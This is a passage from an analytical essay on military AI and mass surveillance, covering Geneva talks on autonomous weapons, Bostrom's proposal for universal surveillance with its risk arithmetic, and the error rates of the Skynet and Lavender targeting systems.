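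In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. His concern is reasonable, because a short test would probably miss the rare conditions in which a weapon fails. But yearly reviews could help if they take account of failures in combat.

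The Pentagon already has trouble following its own principles for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. Meanwhile, Hegseth wants a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

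### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed military AI more broadly at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The summits produce voluntary principles, and support from the strongest military powers has weakened. The United States and China both endorsed the first statement. China did not endorse the second, and neither country signed the third.

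Talks on binding rules for autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on what future rules might contain but left open whether those rules would be legally binding. The convention's 128 member states were due to take the next step at a Review Conference that began on 16 November.

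Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Opponents of a treaty generally argue that existing humanitarian law is adequate. That law already obliges armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions, whatever weapon they use. Ukraine relies heavily on AI-guided drones, but it supported a new protocol or was at least open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). In 2022, China proposed banning only a narrow class of autonomous weapons. Among other conditions, a weapon would be banned only if nobody could stop it once it had started.

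The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. The conference ended with a compromise in the early hours of 21 November, after negotiations through the night. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an "instrument" and will then recommend whether it should be binding. The secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the outcome a "significant achievement", but the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

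Supporters of a treaty could move the talks to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In October, 163 states backed a resolution there calling for negotiations. In the 1990s, countries that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines left the Geneva process and wrote their own treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently withdrawn. If the main military powers stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it might still discourage the use of these weapons, but it would not bind the countries most likely to fight a flash war.

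The content of a treaty matters as much as its legal form. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. The Zaporizhzhia drone apparently targeted propane tanks, so the ban on targeting people might not cover it, even though it killed three people. The experts' mandate also centres on humanitarian law, which protects civilians but does little to stop two automated fleets from provoking each other.

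Inspectors would have trouble enforcing any of these rules. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked alike from outside, though a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement can distinguish a drone that follows an operator's choice from one that makes its own, since both can have the same body, camera and computer. The difference is in the software, and Ukrainian specialists could read the code from Zaporizhzhia only because nobody had encrypted it.

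## Bostrom's proposal for universal surveillance

An attacker would need millions of drones and many helpers to kill a million people with drones. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if somebody invented a way for one person to do that much damage alone. He concluded that civilisation might then survive only if states watched everyone all the time. He did not say that states should build such a system, though critics sometimes read him that way.

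### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and being unable to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. They might have tried to keep this secret, but others would soon have made the same discovery. No government could have removed all the glass and metal from circulation. He thinks some people would have destroyed cities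 out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes.
- States have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital interests are at stake.
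- People and governments have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Today 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people, which is 1,200 times the usual threshold for a catastrophe of a million deaths.

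Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | His example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful states gain a strong incentive to cause it | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive |
| 2b | Many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation | A much worse form of global warming |
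| 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden, disastrous flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Surveillance of individuals mainly addresses Type 1 vulnerabilities. It would do little about a state that feared losing its nuclear submarines, a case closer to Type 2a. Bostrom thinks it could make wars between states worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments having strong control over their people.

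### The high-tech panopticon

A panopticon is a prison designed so that a guard can watch any inmate at any time. Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" would do this for whole populations:

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. People may take it off only in places that have enough sensors of their own.
2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
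3. If the AI detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer can question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, the police or a drone. Wearers who ignore repeated warnings may face arrest.

Software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces and names until an investigation required them. People and AI would also monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers of the full range of ways a government could use it.

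Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 per cent of world output. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system could still save money overall by reducing crime. But $140 is an assumption, and the real cost would depend on how often the AI raised an alarm. If it flagged each person once a year and an officer spent five minutes on each case, the work would take about 370,000 full-time officers. It would take about 135 million if the AI flagged each person once a day.

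Bostrom's endorsement is conditional. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The more likely it is to be true, the stronger the reason it gives for surveillance. He says other considerations could outweigh this reason, and he does not judge the overall balance. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as screening staff in some biology laboratories and letting only a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

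One reader, commenting on the online essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, defended Bostrom by saying that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of biotechnology could kill billions. Bostrom's claim is broader. His paper's policy summary says that a general ability to deal with Type 1 inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases before the invention exists.

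### The chance that somebody tries

Suppose a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of trying. The chance that nobody tries in a given year is 0.999999 to the power of one million, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one attempt is therefore about 63 per cent. In general,

chance of at least one attempt = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × years)

where N is the number of people able to do it and p is each person's yearly chance of trying. The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same model to estimate how long a civilisation with advanced biotechnology might last.

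The table changes one assumption at a time. In the starting case every attempt succeeds.

| Change to the starting case | Chance of a successful attack in one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 people are able, instead of a million | 10% | 63% |
| Each person's yearly chance of trying is one in 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Each person's chance is one in a million over 40 years, not per year | 2.5% | 22% |
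| One attempt in ten succeeds | 10% | 63% |
| The police stop 99 per cent of attempts | 1% | 10% |

Bostrom suggests that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. This is a share of people, not a yearly rate, so the row that spreads each person's chance over 40 years matters. If exactly one person among the million belonged to the residual and acted once in 40 years, the yearly risk would be far below 63 per cent, though a 22 per cent chance per decade would still be terrible.

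Errors in these assumptions multiply together. If the number of able people, their willingness and their success rate are each a tenth of their starting values, the yearly chance falls from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Nobody has measured any of the three, because the technology does not yet exist.

The formula also assumes that people act independently. If attackers always worked in groups of ten, the starting case would produce an attack about once a decade instead of once a year. Uncertainty about p, the average person's willingness, also lowers the chance of an attempt in the first year. If p is equally likely to be zero or two in a million, its average is still one in a million, but the chance falls to 43 per cent. The number of people able to attack may grow, however. Sotos calculates that growth of 1 per cent a year would cut a civilisation's median survival time from 600 years to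 about 190.

Sotos estimated how many people might become able to end civilisation by counting the names on scientific articles about genetic techniques. Nearly 180,000 names appeared on at least five articles in eight years. In a later essay, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), Sotos calculated that if 3,000 biologists knew how to end civilisation and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, civilisation's median survival time would be 231 years. With 30,000 such biologists it would be 23 years, and the same formula gives less than four years for 180,000.

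Writing articles on genetics is very different from being able to cause a pandemic, and Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms. If all 180,000 people he counted in 2017 had been able to end civilisation, it would have had about a 20 per cent chance of surviving the nine years since. Its survival is mild evidence that most of them are unable to end it, or are less willing to than he assumed.

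### Testing the premises

Civilisation's survival so far is weak evidence that no invention could destroy it, because nobody would be left to record it if one had. Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to treating invention as a random draw. New technologies build on existing ones, so he proposes mapping which inventions lead to which and avoiding the dangerous lines of research. Such a map could help funders decide which experiments to support, but a detailed one would also help an attacker. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself spread dangerous information.

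The calculation also assumes that skill and motive are unrelated, although people who want mass death may be worse than average at causing it. CSIS notes that members of terrorist groups are not usually elite scientists, that untrained attackers often fail because of stress or inexperience, and that experimenting with new weapons exposes a group to infiltration. If people with the necessary skill were one-tenth as likely as others to want a catastrophe, the yearly chance in the starting case would fall to 10 per cent.

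This protection has limits. Sotos points out that some people may acquire the skill in order to use it, and they are almost certain to try. The protection would also weaken as the technology became easier to use. In the easy-nukes case, almost everyone has the skill, so whether they use it depends only on motive.

Sotos gives several reasons to doubt that defences would keep pace with the threat. In a pandemic, health authorities would have to detect the disease, identify its cause, and develop and distribute perhaps billions of doses of a treatment before the disease took hold. An attacker could then switch to a different microbe. His argument is strongest for drugs and vaccines that work against one disease. Cleaner indoor air would help against many airborne diseases at once, but no comparable defence exists against a nuclear explosion. Bostrom lists air filtration among the technologies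 worth promoting. Filtration would not have to be perfect, because if it cut deaths from 15 per cent of the population to 1 per cent, 80 million people would still die, but civilisation would probably survive.

Surveillance has to detect an attack in time to stop it. Bostrom says this depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are and whether they look different from harmless activity. Someone might need only minutes to prepare a glass-and-battery bomb. A biologist growing a dangerous virus might make the same hand movements as one developing a vaccine, so the AI would either miss some attackers or flag many innocent researchers.

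The system would also have to cover nearly every country. Suppose it stopped every attacker within its reach, but 5 per cent of the people able to attack lived in countries that refused to join. In the starting case, the chance of a successful attack would still be about 5 per cent a year and 39 per cent over ten years. Bostrom accepts that a single country could undermine the system. He compares a country that refused to join, even if it did so to protect its citizens' privacy, to a failed state that shelters terrorists. Under his hypothesis, one dominant superpower could impose surveillance on everyone else. Trying this against a nuclear-armed country could start a war as deadly as the attack the superpower wanted to prevent.

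### The risk of lasting tyranny

A government with enough surveillance to stop anyone from preparing an attack can also prevent people from organising an opposition. Dictatorships have often ended in revolts or coups, but people have to plan these in secret, which would be almost impossible under universal surveillance. If every country had the same system, nobody could flee abroad or organise resistance from there. Such a tyranny could last a very long time and might itself count as a catastrophe.

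Democracies might misuse the system. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) cites a European Parliament committee that documented many cases of democratic governments using spyware against their own citizens. The researcher Steven Feldstein, quoted in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), found that even democracies with strong legal traditions "frequently fail to protect individual rights" in their surveillance programmes. These abuses fall far short of permanent tyranny, but the governments responsible had much weaker tools than the panopticon would give them.

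Bostrom takes the objection seriously and calls a system built in advance but not fully switched on "turnkey totalitarianism". The first of his three replies is that engineers could divide control, so that the system works only with the permission of several independent bodies and each official sees only the information they need. He admits that nobody knows how likely this is to succeed. A government determined to seize power could also replace the people who run those bodies.

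His second reply is that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic after an attack. That is plausible if the safeguards remain in place during the panic. Otherwise, a frightened government would already have a working system and could remove its limits much faster than it could have built a new system.

The third reply is that some added risk of tyranny may be worth accepting. That depends on probabilities nobody knows. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a technology emerges this century that would devastate civilisation without surveillance, and that surveillance would prevent the disaster nine times in ten. Surveillance would then reduce the risk of devastation by 4.5 percentage points. But if the system had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of producing a lasting tyranny, the risk over the century would be almost 10 per cent. If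 the two outcomes are equally bad, surveillance would do more harm than good. If the chance of such a technology were 50 per cent, surveillance would be clearly worthwhile. The case for waiting is therefore strong while the danger is hypothetical, although Bostrom answers that a government might get only days of warning and would need years to build the system.

Ćirković adds that surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards kill her father and later invites aliens to invade Earth. The novel is not evidence of how often this happens. If surveillance stopped 90 per cent of attempts, the number of would-be attackers would have to rise tenfold to cancel the benefit, but if it stopped 30 per cent, a rise of 43 per cent would be enough. The objection is therefore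 strongest against surveillance that is oppressive but not very effective.

Even so, Ćirković defends Bostrom against the charge of promoting totalitarianism, and accepts that something like the panopticon might be necessary if the world is unlucky enough. He would first try to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilisation, by limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalising their followers and victims. But Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a technology might be so destructive that one remaining attacker would be enough. In the starting case, where one attempt is expected each year, halving it would cut the yearly chance of at least one attempt from 63 to 39 per cent. The benefit would be much smaller if hundreds of people were ready to try.

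## Skynet and Lavender, two systems for picking out suspected militants

At least two governments have reportedly used software to search data on whole populations for militants, though none has built Bostrom's panopticon. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, did this in Pakistan with a programme called Skynet. Israeli intelligence officers say their army did it in Gaza with a system called Lavender. Neither system was used to find people who could kill a million others, but leaks about both include error rates, which governments almost never publish.

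### How Skynet worked

American forces killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011 after the CIA tracked one of his couriers, partly through phone records. Other couriers might lead to other al-Qaeda leaders, and the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015) describes an attempt to find more couriers with machine learning. It is a set of slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept (2015) published.

The analysts used metadata, which records when and where a phone connected and to whom, but not what anyone said. According to a second NSA presentation, the records came from major Pakistani phone companies. They covered about 55 million "selectors", meaning phone numbers or SIM cards, that had been in Pakistan and in no other country except possibly Afghanistan. One person may have several selectors.

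The analysts calculated 80 features for each selector, such as how many mobile masts it had connected to, which shows how much its owner travels. The second presentation lists other behaviour that interested the NSA, including swapping SIM cards often, receiving calls but never making them, staying away overnight and travelling between Peshawar and Lahore.

They then tested whether a program could recognise a courier it had not seen before:

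1. The analysts had seven phone numbers, each paired with a SIM card, that they linked to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders.
2. They set one pair aside and trained the program to distinguish the other six from the phones of ordinary Pakistanis.
3. They checked how highly the program scored the missing pair, compared with 100,000 randomly chosen phones that they assumed were innocent.
4. They repeated this for each of the seven pairs.

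Their first program averaged the couriers' features and measured how far each phone was from that average. To find half of the couriers, it had to flag at least 20 per cent of the innocent phones. A random forest found half of the couriers while flagging 0.18 per cent of the innocent phones. This method builds many decision trees, each of which sorts phones by a series of questions, such as whether a phone used more than a certain number of masts. The method trains each tree on a different random part of the data. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's.

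To get more examples, the analysts searched NSA reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns. Training on these as well cut the false positive rate to 0.008 per cent.

Both rates depend on very few phones. Of the 100,000 innocent phones, 0.18 per cent is 180 and 0.008 per cent is eight. Half of the seven couriers is three or four. A program that finds four of seven couriers could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 18 to 90 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

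Nobody had confirmed that the additional examples were couriers, and because the analysts chose them for their travel patterns, the program would have learned to favour those patterns. Adding them also made the results slightly worse on another measure in the slides, which gives a higher score when known couriers are near the very top of the program's list.

The data scientist Patrick Ball criticised Skynet in Ars Technica in 2016. He said that the NSA had too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and that a test on the records used for training would be worthless. The slides show that the analysts set each courier aside before testing, which answers the second criticism but not the first.

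### What the error rates imply

A false positive rate of 0.18 per cent over 55 million phones would flag about 99,000 phones belonging to innocent people. If there were 100 couriers with one phone each, and the program found half of them, its precision would be 50 / (50 + 99,000), so about one flagged phone in 2,000 would belong to a courier.

Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how many couriers there were. The table shows how the result changes with that number, assuming the program always finds half of the couriers.

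| Couriers among 55 million phones | Flags that are right at 0.18% false positives | Flags that are right at 0.008% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 880 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 89 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 |

At the lower rate, the program would wrongly flag 4,400 phones. McKendrick (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, gives a figure of about 15,000 people. The higher figure comes from applying the rate to Pakistan's whole population, most of whom were not in the data.

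If there were 100 couriers, the program could wrongly flag no more than one phone in 1.1 million for half of its flags to be right. The analysts could not have known whether it met that standard, because a test on 100,000 phones is far too small to measure such a low rate.

The NSA could, however, start with the highest-scoring phones instead of acting on every phone above a threshold. Among the top 500, the analysts found 21 that the agency was already monitoring. A random 500 would have included 0.64 such phones on average, so the program was detecting something that interested the NSA. But this is weaker evidence that it could find couriers. If the random figure covers all 55 million phones, it implies that the agency was already monitoring roughly 70,000 of them, and it is very unlikely that most of those belonged to couriers.

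### The journalist near the top of the list

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, but he denied belonging to either. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and reported on the Taliban for years. The evidence appeared to reflect a reporter's normal contact with sources, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ troubled by report US spied on Al-Jazeera journalist in Pakistan* (2015).

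Zaidan was apparently under suspicion before Skynet scored him. The slide includes his watch list number, so the government probably already had a file on him, as The Intercept points out. The slides present his high score as a success but give no evidence for the label. If the watch list was wrong about him, the analysts were counting an error as a success.

His phone may really have moved like a courier's, since he travelled to meet some of the same people. Following him might even have led the Americans to al-Qaeda's leaders. In a letter of May 2010, bin Laden warned that someone might be tracking Zaidan without his knowledge. So a high score could give an intelligence agency a reason to monitor a phone without indicating whether its owner was a militant, though monitoring a journalist's phone would seriously harm press freedom.

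### Whether Skynet scores led to strikes

The Ars Technica article suggested that Skynet might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. Martin Robbins replied in The Guardian that there was no evidence the United States had used Skynet's results to choose whom to kill. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* argues that this kind of analysis was much more likely to be one of several sources for decision-makers. The second NSA presentation supports that view. It describes a person who examines the travel reports, decides which ones matter and checks whom the suspect meets.

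The number of deaths is also evidence against an automatic kill list. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimates that American drones killed about 2,500 to 4,000 people in Pakistan from 2004 onwards, so the United States was not attacking everyone on a list of 99,000. No public document connects a Skynet score to a particular strike.

The scores may still have had some influence. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014, "we kill people based on metadata", and the NSA refused to tell The Intercept how it used Skynet's results. Even a score used only to choose which suspects an analyst examines can affect who dies, especially if the analyst treats it as independent confirmation of an old watch-list entry.

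### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

The evidence on Lavender comes from testimony rather than documents. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) reported that it could not verify their accounts.

The officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system had learned from data on known members and looked for people with similar features. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a score, as could frequent changes of phone or address. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. Most of them were supposedly low-ranking members of Hamas's military wing, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System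 'Lavender' to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets*.

The length of the list depended on the threshold, which the army could raise or lower, and on who counted as a member. One officer said that the training data included civil defence workers. Another said that it included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A program trained on such examples will mark similar people as members, and a reviewer who uses the same loose definition will agree.

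About two weeks into the war, which began in October 2023, the army approved widespread use of the list. Intelligence staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 per cent were right. The mistakes included police officers, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant and people who had acquired a militant's old phone.

If 10 per cent of 37,000 marks were wrong, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. Because the sample had 300 names, the true error rate could be from about 7 to 13 per cent, which would mean between 2,500 and 5,000 people were wrongly marked. Lowering the threshold later would probably have raised the error rate, because it would have added people whose data looked less like a militant's.

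Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was male. One officer described himself to Abraham as only a "rubber stamp". The check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a policeman. At 20 seconds per name, the whole list would take about 206 hours, or one working week for five people. Spending an hour on each name would have taken 100 analysts about 46 eight-hour days. The army had the staff to do this for some of the list, but not at the speed it wanted.

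The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* describes another system reported by +972, called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted the military when a marked person went home, often to their family. The officers said that early in the war the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant. Any mark, right or wrong, could therefore lead to the death of a whole household. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, so 3,700 is not an estimate of how many people were killed by mistake.

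### The Israeli denial and later evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied that they do not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. They described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants whom the army could attack. Under their directives, analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition.

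Part of the military's account is compatible with what the officers said, because a directive can require an independent check while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, compares the two accounts and quotes the military's rejection of any policy "to kill tens of thousands of people". The officers were describing how quickly and loosely the army chose its targets, which could kill many civilians even without such a policy.

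The claim that the military does not try to predict who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In February 2023 an officer in charge of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, gave a talk at Tel Aviv University about a machine-learning tool that did this. The tool ranked people by their resemblance to known members of a group, and the unit chose a threshold. The officer said that people made the final decisions. The talk does not confirm the 37,000 names or the 20-second checks, but it shows that the unit had worked on the same kind of system before the war.

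Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) also examined Lavender, partly using material the Israeli military had published, including personal data on Gaza residents that it apparently posted by mistake. Human Rights Watch considered the ratings a risky basis for military decisions. Some of the signals the officers described become much less informative in a war. Hundreds of thousands of people in Gaza fled their homes, and many of them changed or borrowed phones, which could raise their ratings as suspected militants in a program trained on prewar data.

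Two later investigations support parts of the officers' account. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued at the start of the war let officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that named more than 47,000 members of the two groups' military wings. As of May 2025 it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, or 17 per cent of the 53,000 deaths that Gaza's health ministry had counted by then. Some of the other dead were probably fighters missing from the database, and the Israeli military disputed the figures. The database also cannot show how many people died because someone was wrongly marked as a militant, since most civilians in a bombed building were never the target.

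### Two systems with similar error rates

| | Skynet | Lavender |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | 55 million phones | About 2.3 million people |
| Base rate | 1 in 550,000, if there were 100 couriers | About 1 in 70, if 90% of marks were right and nobody was missed |
| Who counted as a member | A courier for al-Qaeda's leaders, from seven known phones and later from NSA reports | A member of a military wing, reportedly with some police and civil defence workers included |
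| What a flag led to | More analysis; any part in strikes is unproven | Reportedly a bombing, often after a 20-second check |
| Who could correct an error | NSA analysts | Intelligence officers, who did not have to look at the raw data |

Most of the difference in precision comes from the base rate, because militants were far more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan. Lavender's 3,700 wrong marks among about 2.3 million people would be a false positive rate of 0.16 per cent, almost the same as Skynet's 0.18 per cent. Yet about 90 per cent of Lavender's marks would be right, compared with 0.05 per cent of Skynet's if there were 100 couriers. Measured only against men, the people Lavender was meant to find, Lavender's false positive rate would be at least twice as high.

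Lavender was therefore probably both much more precise and much more dangerous than Skynet, because an officer who finds that nine marks out of ten are right may stop checking for the wrong one. People are most prone to automation bias with this kind of system, and the officers said that the army treated Lavender's output almost as if it were a human decision.

The people affected could do very little about a mistake. Zaidan and another journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, sued the American government in 2017 because they believed it had put them on a list of people to kill. A judge dismissed Zaidan's claim because he lacked evidence that he was on such a list, evidence he could hardly have obtained. Kareem's case ended after the government argued that the information was a state secret, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. In Gaza, people would not have known that they had been marked.

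The armies were better placed to find errors, but only if they checked for them. Israeli officers said the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants to save time. If so, it could no longer find out whether the people it had killed were the ones on the list, or use its mistakes to correct the program.

The law sets no minimum score for treating someone as a militant. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, quoted in Just Security, a person "shall be considered to be a civilian" in case of doubt, but neither the United States nor Israel has joined that treaty. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual used to reject this presumption, but a 2023 revision tells commanders to presume that people are civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise. A score of 90 out of 100 may count as such information, but its meaning depends on the threshold, the definition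 of membership and the sample used, and the commander will probably never have seen any of them.

### Microsoft and the recorded phone calls

A system like Lavender needs data on nearly everyone. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Sources in the unit had a slogan for the project, "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands reportedly held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to about 200 million hours of audio. It would take 100,000 people working full time for a year to listen to that much audio, so the recordings are useful in bulk only if software can transcribe and search them.

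The Israeli military said that Microsoft did not work with it on storing or processing data, but Microsoft's own review contradicted this. On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence for parts of the report, including the military's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, then cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of the defence ministry.

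Microsoft's decision is the best confirmation that Israel collected Palestinian communications on a very large scale, because the company had a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong. In May 2025 it had said that an earlier review found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. But the company relied on its own business records and did not look at the stored data, so it could not confirm what the recordings contained. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit had used calls to prepare air strikes. Microsoft's decision does not establish that or connect the recordings to Lavender.

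The decision also shows that a supplier can act where no court has. Microsoft made it within two months of the report, but sources said that Unit 8200 had moved the data elsewhere, possibly to Amazon, within days of the first article. Withdrawing a service can make mass surveillance slower and more expensive, but it works much better if other suppliers also refuse to provide it.

### The case against predictive data mining

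Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limits of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that programs like Skynet could not work well. They distinguished predictive data mining, which starts with a pattern of behaviour and looks for anyone who fits it, from an investigator's search for a suspect's contacts, addresses and purchases.

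Jonas and Harper accepted that pattern searches work for credit-card fraud. Banks see huge numbers of frauds, customers soon report the ones that the software misses, and a phone call settles a false alarm. Terrorist attacks are rare and differ from one another, so there are too few examples to reveal a reliable pattern. A false alarm can also ruin an innocent person's life, and large numbers of false alarms keep investigators away from real suspects.

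Jonas and Harper's main example was the attacks of September 2001. The CIA knew about two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, before the attacks, and both were living in the United States under their own names. Jonas and Harper argued that ordinary searches for the two men could have led to others in the plot through shared addresses and phone numbers. Such links are easier to find after an attack than before one, but finding these would not have required a statistical model.

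The US National Research Council reached a similar conclusion in 2008, when it called the automated identification of terrorists neither feasible nor desirable. After the 2001 attacks, German police compared data on millions of people against a profile of a terrorist "sleeper", using characteristics such as religion, and found no sleepers. McKendrick gives a British example of why such profiles fail. Male converts to Islam were more likely than other Muslims to have been convicted of terrorism, but fewer than three in 10,000 had been, and more than 90 per cent of convicted terrorists were not male converts.

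McKendrick nevertheless thinks that prediction could be legitimate if a flag is only "a cue for human attention". Police and intelligence agencies already have to guess whom to watch, and a tested model might help them watch fewer innocent people. They can also measure the model's error rate, whereas an officer's intuition usually goes untested. Her argument holds only if the agency tests the model properly and limits what it does to people before a human investigation has found real evidence.

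One case supports her. Before Salman Abedi killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena in May 2017, an experimental program had picked him out for another look. MI5, the British security service, had scheduled a meeting to discuss the results, but the attack came nine days before it. The program had searched about 20,000 people whom MI5 had previously investigated, a group with a far higher share of dangerous people than the British population as a whole. Jonas and Harper could also cite the case in their favour, since the search began with people who had already come under suspicion.

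### What newer models can and cannot repair

Modern AI weakens some of the objections from 2006. A language model can translate calls, read reports and combine sources that Skynet's program could not use. It could have shown that Zaidan's phone belonged to a well-known reporter, whose work explained his travels. Models trained on large amounts of unlabelled data also need fewer confirmed examples to learn a new category.

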